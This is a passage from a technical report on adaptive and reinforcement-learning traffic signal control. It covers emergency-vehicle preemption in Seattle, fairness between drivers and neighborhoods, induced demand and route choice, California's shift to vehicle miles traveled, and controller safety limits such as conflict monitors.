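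Its system, Green Wave, uses live dispatch data from the fire department to preempt signals well ahead of a vehicle, so it isn't limited by the short range of roadside detectors. According to FHWA, the system works from parameters that staff enter in the software, and FHWA's account doesn't mention RL. The evaluation covered 23 signals over about 2.25 miles.

| Measure | August 2023 | May 2024 to May 2025 | August 2024 |
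|---|---|---|---|
| Average responder speed | 17.3 mph | 25 mph | Not available |
| Arrivals on green | 58.6% | 75.7% | 67% |

When August is compared with August, the improvement in arrivals on green falls from 17 percentage points to 8. The other 9 points may come from later changes to the settings or from seasonal differences. The same check can't be done for speed because of how the system stored its data. Seattle switched on Green Wave on 29 August, so it ran for three days of the "before" month, but this should make little difference. All the figures come from the system's own platform, and the evaluation doesn't report how many trips they are based on.

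The average speed rose by 45 percent, from 17.3 to 25 mph, but that cuts travel time over a fixed distance by only about 31 percent. A fire engine that drove the whole 2.25 miles would take 324 seconds instead of 468. Yet according to the project's executive summary, Green Wave sped up responder times by "more than 40 percent". A 40 percent cut in travel time would have required an average speed of almost 29 mph.

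Even the 31 percent reduction applies only to the time spent on these streets. If they account for three minutes of a seven-minute response, the whole response becomes 55 seconds, or 13 percent, shorter, which is still valuable in an emergency. The city's web page, SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025), has a different error. It reports that arrivals on green improved "by 129 percent", which would put them at an impossible 134 percent of all arrivals. The new share is 129 percent *of* the old one, an increase of 29 percent.

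Seattle expected preemption to increase delay on side streets and wanted to check that the effects ended within 15 minutes of each preemption. It could not measure the delay or how long the effects lasted because of faulty controllers, incorrect set-up at some junctions and communication failures.

### When the lights stop following the agent

A city that installs an RL controller would probably keep its existing preemption, so the two would have to work together. The *EMVLight* experiments come closest to testing whether they can, since they add a green wave to other learned controllers. But *EMVLight* tracks emergency travel times throughout those controllers' training, which suggests that the green wave was already active then.

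A preemption could distort the value estimates of a controller that keeps learning on the street. Take the small Q-learning agent from the start of this report, which estimated −55 for changing to the side road and −60 for extending the main road's green. It chooses to change, but a preemption holds the main road green. Twenty vehicles are standing at the end of the interval, so the reward is −20, and the best estimate in the new state is −70. The agent's new estimate for changing is −20 + 0.9 × (−70) = −83, so it lowers the stored value to −57.8. A second identical preemption would lower it to −60.3. The agent would then choose to extend the green in that situation, even though the signal did not change to the side road in either interval. Engineers can prevent this by deleting such intervals from the training data or by freezing the controller.

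A frozen controller can still have trouble after a preemption, because the network's response is hard to predict when the main road's green and the side-road queue are both longer than any in training. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar detector readings brought one junction close to gridlock. A long preemption could also trip the ten-second cut-off in Zhang, Zachár and colleagues' interface, which would then send no more commands until it was reset. Adding random preemptions to the training simulator would prepare the agent for some of this. The ordinary controller could also run the exit stage and clear the worst queue before handing back control.

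Pedestrians who want to cross the main road have to wait through the whole preemption. Someone who waits another 60 seconds after already waiting 40 is well past the point at which many people cross on red, while an emergency vehicle is approaching at speed. None of the three RL systems counts pedestrians' waiting time in its reward, and Seattle's plan for evaluating Green Wave had no measure of it either.

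## Fairness between drivers, side streets and neighborhoods

When a city gives a fire engine priority, it decides who should wait. A controller that minimizes total delay also makes some people wait for the benefit of others, but nobody at the city chose them. The people who wait may be a few drivers delayed far longer than everyone else, all the traffic on a side street, or the residents of a whole neighborhood, and each case needs its own measure.

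The simplest measure of fairness to individual drivers is the longest wait. Because it depends on a single vehicle, it varies widely between simulations, so researchers often report the 95th or 99th percentile, the wait that only 5 or 1 percent of drivers exceed. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) also measure starvation, defined as the longest time that the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.

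Two indices describe how evenly waiting is spread over all N drivers. Jain's index comes from computer networking:

J = (Σ w)² / (N Σ w²)

Here w is one driver's wait. The index is 1 if everyone waits equally long and 1/N if one driver does all the waiting. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, runs the other way. It is 0 for equal waits and approaches 1 as the waiting falls on fewer drivers:

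G = Σ Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2N² w̄)

The double sum covers every pair of drivers, and w̄ is the average wait. *Fine-grained Measurement of Vehicle Delay Fairness* (Buchnik, Kalvari and colleagues, 2025) calculates a Gini index of delay from real traffic data for more than 5,100 junctions in Rio de Janeiro, Hamburg and Seattle. Neither index measures how long the waits are, so both give a perfect score if every driver waits five minutes.

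The natural measure of fairness for side streets is the gap between the average or median waits on the side street and the main road. For neighborhoods, it is the average delay of trips that start or end in each district.

### A lower average and a four-minute wait

In this invented example, a city replaces the controller at one junction. Everyone making the same movement waits the same time.

| Movement | Vehicles per hour | Wait before (seconds) | Wait after (seconds) |
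|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1,200 | 30 | 22 |
| Side street, straight on | 200 | 40 | 45 |
| Side street, left turn | 20 | 50 | 240 |

Drivers on the main road save 9,600 vehicle-seconds an hour and the others lose 4,800, so a controller that minimizes total delay selects the new timings, although the comparison comes out differently under other measures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
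| Average wait (seconds) | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| Longest wait (seconds) | 50 | 240 |
| Jain index | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Gini index | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sum of squared waits (millions) | 1.45 | 2.14 |

Comparing the two roads' averages would show that the average wait on the side street rises from 41 to 63 seconds, but not that some of its drivers wait four minutes.

Minimizing total delay is hardest on people who arrive alone. Suppose each interruption adds 120 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road. Four cars on a side street accumulate that much waiting in 30 seconds, but a single car takes two minutes, so the controller is much less likely to stop the main road for it.

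### Squares, limits and the worst-off driver

Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, changed the reward so that a vehicle counts for more the longer it has waited:

r = −Σ [1 + α(2d − 1)]

The sum covers every waiting vehicle, d is the number of seconds each has waited so far, and α sets the weight on fairness. A vehicle adds 1 + α to the penalty in its first second, 1 + 3α in its second and 1 + 5α in its third. The odd numbers up to 2w − 1 add up to w², so a wait of w seconds adds w + αw² in total. With α = 0, the agent minimizes total waiting time.

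At the invented junction, any α above about 0.007 makes the old timings score better than the new ones. With α = 0.01, the single car on the side street reaches a penalty of 120 after about 70 seconds instead of 120 seconds. Raeis and Leon-Garcia used α = 2, which makes the squared term dominate, so a 30-second wait gets a penalty of 30 + 1,800. They also gave their agent the total waiting time on each approach, which it needs to tell a long wait from a short one. The Manchester agent that ignored pedestrians did not have this information.

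Another approach is to limit the longest wait and optimize efficiency within that limit. *Vehicle-Level Fairness-Oriented Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that signals don't need perfect fairness, so waits below the limit can be as unequal as efficiency requires. Its RL method estimates both average efficiency and the longest wait in the lanes, and penalizes waits over the limit, adjusting the penalty's weight during training. As with Satheesh and Powell's skipping limits, the learned penalty discourages violations but can't rule them out.

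A max-min objective scores signal timings only by the outcome for the worst-off person. At the invented junction, timings that cut the main road's wait from 30 to 10 seconds would score worse if they raised the left turn's wait from 50 to 51. Weng (2019) makes the same objection in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, using benefits instead of waits, because max-min ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100.

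Weng therefore used a generalized Gini objective, which ranks the groups from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. Equal weights would make it a plain sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off group would make it max-min. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) halves the weight from each group to the next. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the average waits at the invented junction score 77.5 before the change (50 + 20 + 7.5) and 268 after it, so the new timings are worse by this objective.

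That result depends on comparing average waits. If the objective compares each movement's total waiting, the main road looks worst off because it has the most vehicles. The left turn's 20 drivers accumulate only 4,800 vehicle-seconds of waiting an hour, even when each waits four minutes, compared with 26,400 on the main road. The weighted score then improves from 40,250 to 32,100, so the new timings are accepted under an objective that was meant to be fair.

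Islam and Li's reward has a similar weakness. It penalizes differences in queue length between approaches. A single car counts as a queue of one no matter how long it waits, so the penalty is small if the other queues are also short.

### What fairness cost in RL experiments

In Weng's simulation of one junction with eight lanes, the average wait over 20 runs was 420.72 time steps with an ordinary DQN agent and 427.05 with the version that used the generalized Gini objective. The fairer controller made the average wait 1.5 percent longer but distributed waits much more evenly between lanes.

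*Learning Fair Policies* repeated this kind of test with three RL methods and 50 runs of each. The fair objective lengthened the average wait for all three, but the paper calls this "price of fairness" limited. The fair versions still had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle with an optimized frequency. Both experiments compared lanes or roads, so neither shows the longest wait for any individual driver.

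Raeis and Leon-Garcia looked at individual drivers' waits at a simulated junction of a major and a minor road. Raising α from 0 to 2 substantially reduced both the 95th-percentile wait and the longest wait, but they don't report how much it added to the average wait. Compared with their controller, a rule-based one that doesn't learn let more of the major road's drivers through without any wait, but it also made more of them wait extremely long.

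Liu and colleagues tested their limit on the longest wait in three scenarios, two based on real places and one artificial. They report that the limit made waits fairer and maintained average efficiency.

The delay that fairness adds may vary between networks, but Satheesh and Powell's experiments can't show how much it adds, because they penalized every method they compared for breaking the same limits. On a simulated Hangzhou network with a limit on skipped movements, their controller had 18 percent more average delay than a rival that generally broke the limits more often. On networks from Jinan and New York, it had slightly less delay than that rival.

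Islam and Li report improvements in both fairness and efficiency, but they replaced the signals with robot vehicles driven by RL agents. They tested this in a simulation of 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. With ordinary signals, at least one approach was starved for the whole 500-second measurement. When 90 percent of vehicles were robots, the longest starvation fell to 139.5 seconds. The signals were a weak baseline, since some of the traffic in those runs was gridlocked.

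Shortening very long waits plausibly adds little overall delay at a junction with spare capacity. Such waits usually affect few vehicles, and if they affect twenty drivers an hour, serving those drivers sooner takes only a few extra changes of stage. The added delay should be greater near capacity, where every extra intergreen lengthens the main road's queue.

### When a side street should wait longer

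Unequal waits can be reasonable when traffic flows differ. Wei and colleagues describe a standard method for fixed timings that divides the green time in proportion to the flow in each stage's busiest lane.

Suppose a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour in one lane and a side street carries 300. Each lane can discharge 1,800 an hour, and a 90-second cycle has 80 seconds of green. The proportional rule gives the main road 60 seconds and the side street 20, so both use 75 percent of their capacity. If vehicles arrive evenly, the average wait is

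W = R² / [2C(1 − y)]

R is the length of the red, including intergreens, C is the cycle length, and y is the flow divided by the discharge rate. On average, drivers wait 10 seconds on the main road, 33 seconds on the side street, and 16 seconds overall.

To make everybody wait an equal 21 seconds, an engineer would have to cut the main road's green to about 46 seconds. The main road would then run at 98 percent of its capacity, so random surges in traffic would create long queues. Side-street drivers would each save 12 seconds, but three times as many people on the main road would each lose 11 seconds or more.

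Raeis and Leon-Garcia also warn against maximizing Jain's index, since making all waits equal could reduce the number of vehicles the junction serves. They propose a second RL reward that aims for a fair share of throughput instead of equal waits. It keeps a running total of

T_NS / φ_NS − T_WE / φ_WE

T is the number of vehicles served on each road, and φ is the share that the engineer assigns to it. The total grows only while both roads have traffic, and the penalty increases as the total moves further from zero. In a test, the major road had a weight of 1.5 and the minor road had a weight of 1. Under max-pressure control, regular surges on the minor road disrupted traffic on the major road. The fairness term prevented this disruption, and average waits were shorter on both roads.

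A proportional share can also be too small to use. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) compares two non-learning rules for sharing green time among the entrances to a congested zone. Suppose three entrances need 10, 30 and 80 seconds, but only 60 are available. A proportional rule gives them 5, 15 and 40, half of what each needs. A max-min rule raises all the shares equally, stopping each one when its entrance has enough, which gives them 10, 25 and 25. Five seconds may be less than the minimum green time, so the smallest queue has the most to gain from max-min sharing. The paper says that max-min favors entrances with large requests, but in this example it favors those with smaller ones.

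### Do side streets lose in practice?

*FairLight*, which proposes a fairer RL method, attributes extremely long waits for some vehicles to RL's usual focus on overall performance. Controllers that don't learn can have the same problem. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) simulated five junctions on a main road in Esslingen, Germany, with real afternoon peak demand. None of their controllers uses RL. One follows the general principles of SCOOT and SCATS, whose exact programs are trade secrets, and two others are versions of it modified to be fairer. The table gives delays in seconds, averaged over 20 runs.

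| Controller | Average delay | Longest delay | Gini index | Median, from main road | Median, from side roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS style | 127 | 878 | 0.51 | 115 | 138 |
| Same, counting waits on red | 114 | 852 | 0.50 | 98 | 129 |
| Same, ending some greens early | 129 | 808 | 0.50 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-pressure | 145 | 1,247 | 0.58 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed timings | 325 | 2,677 | 0.64 | 318 | 338 |

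Drivers from side roads had longer median delays under every controller, but the controllers with the least delay were also the fairest. Riehl and colleagues attribute this to how SCOOT and SCATS use saturation. A stage with plenty of green has low saturation, so the controller does not give it more. Max-pressure control has no such check and may leave a short queue waiting for a long time.

The benefit of the fairness changes is less certain. Counting waits on red reduced the median delay by 9 seconds for drivers from side roads and by 17 seconds for those from the main road. Side-road drivers were already worse off, and the gap between the groups grew from 22 to 31 seconds. As printed, the formula can cancel an increase in the busiest stage's green time but cannot shorten that green time. The 26-second difference in the longest delay is also small compared with the variation between runs,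 which had a standard deviation of about 300 seconds.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In one, counting waits raises the controller's average delay from 135 to 143 seconds for drivers from the main road and from 141 to 144 seconds for those from side roads. The overall average should then fall between 143 and 144 seconds, but the other table lists it as 114. Both tables do show shorter average delays with the SCOOT/SCATS-style controllers than with max-pressure control or fixed timings.

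Max-pressure control can sometimes disadvantage the main road instead of the side streets. In Song and colleagues' simulation of a three-junction corridor, the main direction could handle less traffic because vehicles there had to pass three signals, while those on side roads passed only one. The RL controllers did not have this problem, although their reward was only the negative of the queue length. Whether a group is disadvantaged therefore depends on the street layout as well as the objective, and a city has to measure waits for each movement to find out.

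### Which neighborhoods benefit

There is little evidence on fairness between neighborhoods. The gains reported from Pittsburgh, Richardson and Beijing are averages for junctions or roads, so they don't show which residents saved time.

A map of new signals wouldn't show whether nearby residents benefit. Suppose an adaptive signal in a poor district saves 10 seconds for each of 10,000 drivers a day, a total of 28 hours. If only 2,000 of those drivers live nearby, residents save 5.6 hours. If 3,000 local pedestrians each wait 12 seconds longer, they lose 10 hours. Despite the investment, residents lose a net 4.4 hours a day, even before counting the effects of any through traffic that the faster road attracts.

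*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) offers a better method, although it studies coordinating autonomous vehicle fleets rather than signals. It compares delays by district after accounting for trip length, since districts differ in how far their residents travel. In simulations of three city road networks, inequality between districts grew with demand and was consistently larger when the researchers grouped trips by origin than by destination. An evaluation that groups trips only by destination could therefore miss much of the inequality.

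Barth, Boriboonsomsin and colleagues observe in *Intelligent Transportation System Solutions in Disadvantaged Communities* that early projects often take place in affluent cities, which have more funding opportunities and suitable sites. This comparison between cities doesn't show how any one city distributes its signals. Inequality within cities is also plausible, because an agency that can afford adaptive control at only some junctions will tend to choose those where it can reduce vehicle delay the most, which favors busy commuter roads.

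Maintenance matters as much as installation, because an adaptive controller with a broken detector may be no better than a fixed plan. Wei and colleagues note that many junctions have no loop detectors or poorly maintained ones. If repair crews respond mainly to complaints, districts where fewer people complain may wait longer for repairs. *Assessing the Equity of Portland's Traffic Signal Maintenance* describes how Portland, Oregon, reviewed requests about its signals and visits to inspect and maintain them. City staff undertook the review as a starting point after the protests of 2020.

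Data from phones and connected vehicles could reduce the need for roadside detectors, but it leaves out people without a phone or vehicle that supplies it. Suppose software receives data from 20 percent of cars in one district and 5 percent in another, but assumes 10 percent in both. For a queue of ten cars, it will estimate an average of 20 cars in the first district and 5 in the second. If it divides green time in proportion to these estimates, the first queue gets four times as much as the second. The software also has a 60 percent chance of missing all ten cars in the second district, compared with 11 percent in the first.

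The same gap can distort a study of fairness. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* takes its Chicago demand from the city's taxi records, which cover only people who take taxis. Districts where few people take taxis therefore have little influence on the result, however long their residents wait.

There is even less evidence on whether signal delay or crossing time varies with income or race. A well-known experiment on race and crossing the street measured drivers' behavior at a crosswalk without a signal. Streetsblog LA's *study drivers less likely to yield for black pedestrians* (2014) describes how three Black and three white men, similar in age and build and identically dressed, each crossed the same two-lane road 15 times. The Black men waited a third longer than the white men, and twice as many cars passed them before they could cross. A walk signal in every cycle might reduce such a difference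 by making the wait depend less on whether drivers choose to yield, but the experiment didn't test that.

A city could study its own signals with records it already holds. It would need the cycle length, walk time and pedestrian recall setting at each crossing, along with the surrounding area's income and racial makeup. The analysis would also have to account for road type. Seattle's policy, for example, allows longer cycles on main streets between centers than downtown. If poorer residents are more likely to live beside wide main roads, they will wait longer to cross even when engineers apply the same rules everywhere.

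## Induced demand and drivers who change route

Signals that save drivers time also make a road more attractive to people who weren't using it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* (Margiotta, Waddell and colleagues, 2014) lists five ways travelers may respond to a faster road. They may change their route, time of travel, means of transport or destination, or make trips they would not otherwise have made.

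These responses look the same in a traffic count. Suppose new timings bring 100 more cars an hour to a main road in the morning peak. Of those drivers, 60 used to take a parallel street, 20 used to leave earlier, 10 used to take the bus and 10 would have stayed at home. The count rises by 100, but the city has only 20 more car trips. A driver who switches to a more distant supermarket adds miles without adding a trip. The clearest measure of induced demand is therefore the total distance driven across a whole area, which American planners call vehicle miles traveled (VMT).

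Most RL training excludes all five responses, because simulators usually fix demand and routes in advance. Training on real streets would not solve the problem, because people take days or years to respond and the agent optimizes reward over only minutes. If it makes a decision every ten seconds and has a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one day away is 8,640 decisions ahead and is weighted at about 10⁻³⁸ of its value. The agent therefore could not learn that its own timings had attracted extra cars, even if it adapted to them.

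### Two roads into one signal

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how signals and route choice affect each other, often in networks with only two routes. In this example with invented numbers, 1,600 drivers an hour can reach a signal by a narrow road or a wide one. With a constant green, the narrow road could discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour and the wide road 3,600, but the wide road takes 30 seconds longer to drive. The controller divides the green so that both roads use the same share of their capacity, *x*. SCATS, which does not use RL, divides green time on the same principle. Each driver waits 10*x* / (1 − *x*) seconds at the signal, and the example ignores intergreens.

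| Drivers on narrow road | Drivers on wide road | Capacity used | Time lost by narrow road (seconds) | Time lost by wide road, including the longer drive (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 44% | – | 38 |
| 200 | 1,400 | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 800 | 800 | 67% | 20 | 50 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 78% | 35 | 65 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 89% | 80 | – |

The controller keeps the waits equal, so the narrow road is always 30 seconds quicker and drivers keep moving to it. Each car needs twice as much green time there, so every driver who switches makes everyone wait longer. Eventually all 1,600 drivers use the narrow road and lose 80 seconds each. They would lose only 38 seconds each if they all took the wide road. But having everyone on the narrow road is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by going back alone and the controller's rule leaves the signal timing unchanged.

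Giving each road a fixed half of the green time would do better. About 720 drivers would take the narrow road and wait 40 seconds. The others would take the wide road and wait 10 seconds, but the longer drive would make their total travel time the same.

A controller that minimized total waiting for each day's traffic would also end up with everyone on the narrow road. Even an RL agent that had learned to minimize each day's vehicle delay perfectly would therefore take up twice as much of drivers' time as the fixed timings.

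*Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control* (1993) treats this process as an algorithm. The signals stay fixed until drivers settle on their routes, then the controller resets them for the new flows, and the two steps repeat. The paper uses the algorithm both to calculate equilibria and to model, in a highly idealized way, what happens on real roads from day to day.

A signal controller can avoid a poor equilibrium by anticipating how drivers will react. *Traffic assignment and signal control in saturated road networks* chooses the green splits using a model that predicts drivers' routes under each possible setting. In the two-road example, such a controller would give the narrow road so little green that few drivers would use it. The method assumes a fixed number of trips, so it accounts for route changes but not for new travel.

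Another way is P0, a rule without learning that the mathematician Michael Smith proposed in 1979. It multiplies the delay on each approach by the rate at which that approach can discharge traffic, then shifts green time toward the approach with the larger product (Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, 2025, *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*). In the example, a second of delay on the wide road counts double, so the system settles when drivers wait 60 seconds on the narrow road and 30 on the wide one. Everyone loses 60 seconds, which is better than 80 but worse than the 40 under fixed timings.

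P0's advantage appears when traffic is heavier. At 2,500 drivers an hour, traffic under P0 still settles at 60 seconds, with most drivers on the wide road. Under the equal-saturation rule, drivers keep switching to the narrow road. Once 1,100 have switched, the junction has no spare green time and the queues grow without limit, even though the wide road alone could carry everyone. Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015) showed that on a simple network two other responsive rules can fail this way, while P0 keeps queues bounded.

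P0 can also get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Satsukawa and colleagues calculated its equilibria for a short road and a longer, wider one at many levels of demand. With a standard formula for signal delay, two stable equilibria existed at moderate demand. As demand rose toward the peak, everyone stayed on the short road until long delays pushed many drivers onto the wide one, and P0 shifted green time to it. When demand fell again, the drivers and the green time stayed with the wide road, so total travel time was higher than at the same demand before the peak, when everyone used the short road. With one of the other delay formulas, only one equilibrium existed at each level of demand, so the result depends on how delay grows with traffic.

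These results all come from models. Meneguzzer (1997), in *Review of models combining traffic assignment and signal control*, found that the theory was well understood after two decades of work, but that empirical results and real-world applications were lacking.

### What new roads do to traffic

The best evidence on whether faster roads create new travel comes from road building. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that the distance driven in US cities rises in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, and probably slightly less than proportionally for other types of road. Economists call this relationship an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1 percent change in another. With an elasticity of 1, a city with 10 percent more lanes gets 10 percent more driving, so each lane is as busy as before.

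Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so new roads could appear to cause growth that would have happened anyway. Duranton and Turner used instrumental variables to separate that growth from the driving that new roads cause. According to a summary of their estimates in Hedgehog Cycling's *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2022), trucking accounts for 19 to 29 percent of the extra driving, changes in individual behavior for 9 to 39 percent, and people moving to the area for 5 to 21 percent. Traffic diverted from other roads accounts for only about 10 percent. For major urban roads other than interstates, the summary gives an elasticity of driving with respect to road capacity of 0.67 to 0.89.

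Later estimates are similar. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports that researchers in Barcelona found an elasticity of about 1 for highways in 545 European cities. California's transportation department, Caltrans, uses 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways when it assesses road expansions, but acknowledges that the true figure varies between regions (Caltrans, 2025).

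None of these elasticities applies directly to signals, because new timings add no lanes. Margiotta and colleagues add that a driver spends only part of a trip on the improved road and may not respond to a small saving at all. They also point out that measures like these save time mostly at peak hours, when many people are going to work, a trip they make only once a day. Still, they see no reason in principle why time saved by better traffic management should attract fewer trips than time saved by a new lane.

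### What happens when signals improve

Few studies of signal timing measure whether the changes attract new traffic. *Impacts of Traffic Operations Strategies on Passenger Vehicle Use* (Rodier, Handy and Boarnet, 2014) reviewed four studies of signal coordination, which reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions of 1 to 10 percent. None of the four accounted for induced travel, so they probably overstated the benefit.

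Margiotta and colleagues tested how extra traffic would affect a 3.24-mile section of El Camino Real, a main road in the San Francisco Bay Area. They used conventional software, not RL, to optimize the timings of 15 signals in a traffic model. They then kept the new timings and added through traffic. The table shows the average travel time for through traffic and the fuel that all vehicles used in the morning peak hour.

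| Timings and traffic | Travel time (seconds) | Fuel (gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| Old timings | 691 | 699 |
| New timings, same traffic | 589 | 614 |
| New timings, 3% more through traffic | 596 | 632 |
| New timings, 5% more | 601 | 644 |
| New timings, 10% more | 617 | 677 |

A 10 percent increase in through traffic cancels about a quarter of the time that the new timings saved drivers and about three quarters of the fuel saving. A city that retimes signals to cut emissions therefore has more reason to worry about induced demand than one that only wants shorter trips. The experiment can't show how much traffic new timings attract, because the researchers chose the increases. They considered 3 percent the most realistic, based on elasticities from a travel model.

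Those elasticities also suggest that evaluating only the morning peak would miss much of the response. If driving alone in the morning peak became 10 percent faster, about 2.3 percent more people would drive alone then. Solo driving would also rise by 1.2 percent in the evening peak and 1.7 percent at other times, since many people who drive out in the morning also drive home.

Margiotta and colleagues studied traffic data from Atlanta, where the highway agency had introduced ramp meters (signals that control entry to a highway) and cleared incidents faster. Where travel times improved, they found no discernible increase in vehicle miles traveled (VMT) over more than a year. However, the time savings were small, and a year is too short for many people to move house or change jobs because of a faster road. The researchers suggest watching traffic for perhaps two years after such a project.

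In their regional model of the Bay Area, however, which does include such moves, driving increased in proportion to the time saved. Packages of measures that cut congestion substantially still reduced carbon dioxide emissions slightly, but ramp metering on its own increased them slightly.

Arguments about particular streets often lack a proper before-and-after comparison. Packer (2018) argued in *What Does I-5 Ramp Metering Mean for SDOT's Mercer Corridor?* that Seattle's adaptive signals on Mercer Street would induce driving, but the traffic growth described in the article happened between 2010 and 2016, before the city switched the signals on.

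### How much of a 10 percent gain survives

A simple calculation shows how induced demand could shrink a gain. Suppose new timings would cut travel time by 10 percent if traffic stayed the same. Let *e* be the percentage increase in traffic for each 1 percent cut in travel time, and *c* the percentage increase in travel time for each 1 percent of extra traffic. If a gain of *g* percent survives, traffic grows by *eg* percent, which adds *ceg* percent to travel time. Therefore

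g = 10 − ceg, which gives g = 10 / (1 + ce)

| Assumed elasticity, *e* | Gain that survives with spare capacity (*c* = 0.4) | Gain that survives near capacity (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.3% | 6.3% |
| 1.0 | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Both elasticities are assumptions, and neither comes from observing how drivers respond to new signal timings. The lower one is close to the travel model's estimate for solo drivers in the morning peak, and the higher one is the long-run value in a federal model of highway investment. A *c* of 0.4 matches the El Camino Real results, while 3 is an invented value for a road close to capacity.

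The table is also based on the assumption that the whole trip gets faster. If the improved street makes up a quarter of each trip, a 10 percent gain there shortens the trip by only 2.5 percent, and the response is a quarter as large. In the worst case in the table, the surviving gain would be 5.7 percent instead of 2.5. One retimed junction will therefore probably bring little new traffic. This is less likely to hold when a city installs adaptive control at most of its signals, because whole trips then become faster.

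### Are the extra trips a loss?

People make new trips because they expect to benefit from them. Economists usually value the benefit of each new trip at half of what an existing driver gains. Someone who almost made the trip before gains nearly the full time saving, while someone who now finds the trip barely worth making gains almost nothing, so the average is about half.

Margiotta and colleagues applied this rule to El Camino Real. The new timings were worth $987 per morning peak hour to existing traffic. With 3 percent more through traffic, that benefit fell to $955, and adding the new travelers' benefit brought the total to about $970. By this calculation, induced demand reduces the value of the new timings by less than 2 percent.

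The new trips also affect people who aren't driving. The same report estimates the cost of noise, air pollution and greenhouse gases at about 21 cents per vehicle mile. At that rate, the extra 226 miles driven in the hour would cost others about $47, three times what the new travelers gain, and reduce the total benefit to about $923. Most of the 21 cents comes from a 1995 estimate of air pollution costs, and cars have become cleaner since, but the calculation leaves out crashes and the effect of heavier traffic on people walking. On these figures, the new timings are still clearly worthwhile unless the city's aim is to reduce driving.

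### California replaces delay with distance

California has made that aim part of its environmental law. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to assess whether a project would significantly harm the environment. For decades, agencies judged a project's effect on transportation mainly by level of service, a grade based on driver delay.

*SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Governor's Office of Planning and Research (OPR), explains the problem with this measure. An apartment building in a city center scored badly because it added cars to junctions that were already busy, and its developer might have to pay for wider roads. The same building on the edge of town scored better because the roads there were emptier, although its residents would drive much farther. The measure was meant to limit the harm from traffic, but it encouraged development that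 increased traffic.

California's Senate Bill 743, which became law in 2013, led the state to replace driver delay with vehicle miles traveled (VMT) as the measure of a development's environmental impact from traffic. Agencies have had to use VMT for new development since July 1, 2020, and delay alone no longer counts as an environmental impact in most places. Cities may still keep delay standards in their own plans. Agencies may choose their own measure for projects that add road capacity, and Caltrans uses VMT for state highways.

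The change barely affects traffic signals. OPR's *Technical Advisory* (2018) says that a project to add through lanes generally needs an analysis of induced travel, but that retiming signals to improve the flow of vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians generally does not. Caltrans' *Transportation Analysis under CEQA* (2024) keeps this exemption. A California city could therefore install adaptive control without estimating how much traffic it would attract. But the list of exemptions can change, and Caltrans has dropped one for new toll lanes whose tolls were supposed to offset the extra driving.

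Caltrans cites a 2023 report from California's air regulator, which found that vehicle miles traveled per person were still rising, though more slowly than before. The new measure applies only to new projects, and most of the state's homes and roads were built before it took effect, so the rise doesn't show that the measure failed.

Much of the argument is now about how agencies estimate vehicle miles traveled (VMT). Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, a report from the UCLA Institute of Transportation Studies, notes that a project likely to add VMT must now offset the increase or struggle to get approved. Agencies could therefore block a useful road if the elasticity they use is too high, or approve a harmful one if it is too low.

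VMT is also a proxy. It does not measure how long people wait to cross a street, and it counts a mile past a school at 8am the same as a mile on an empty highway at midnight. VMT would make a poor reward for a signal controller, which could reduce driving by holding drivers at red lights longer.

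## Hard limits, fallback plans and manual override

A city can handle some goals outside the reward. It can set rules that hold whatever the learned program does, keep a backup plan for when the program fails, and let an operator take over. In most designs, the learned program requests a stage from a conventional signal controller, which applies its own rules before changing any lights.

### From a request to a green light

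At the simulated Manchester junction, the RL agent that Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton trained chose a stage and requested it from an emulated signal controller. The controller determined which stages were allowed and how to get from one to another, enforced minimum greens and ran the intergreens. Before the north–south stage, it had to run a separate stage for traffic turning right from the north, as the transport authority specified.

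A request can therefore take some time to produce a green. In the earlier fire engine example, the controller needed 29 seconds to finish the pedestrian time and the intergreen, and an agent's request would take just as long.

Designs differ in how they treat a request that comes too early. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam and Schmidtner (2026) simulated RL agents that make a request every four seconds at junctions where a green must last between 20 and 50 seconds. If a requested change isn't yet allowed, the controller keeps the current green and discards the request, so the agent has to repeat the request four seconds later.

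In an American signal cabinet, a separate device called the conflict monitor checks the lights themselves and plays no part in choosing the timings. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lights and compares the signals that are on with a list of combinations that may safely appear together. If conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lights and makes the signals flash, usually until a technician resets it. Because it measures voltages rather than reading the controller's commands, it also catches wiring faults and errors in the controller's software.

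When signals are in flash mode, drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign and pass a flashing yellow with caution. Pedestrian signals go dark. British controllers normally switch all the lights off instead. Either way, nobody gets a conflicting green, but people have to work out who goes first.

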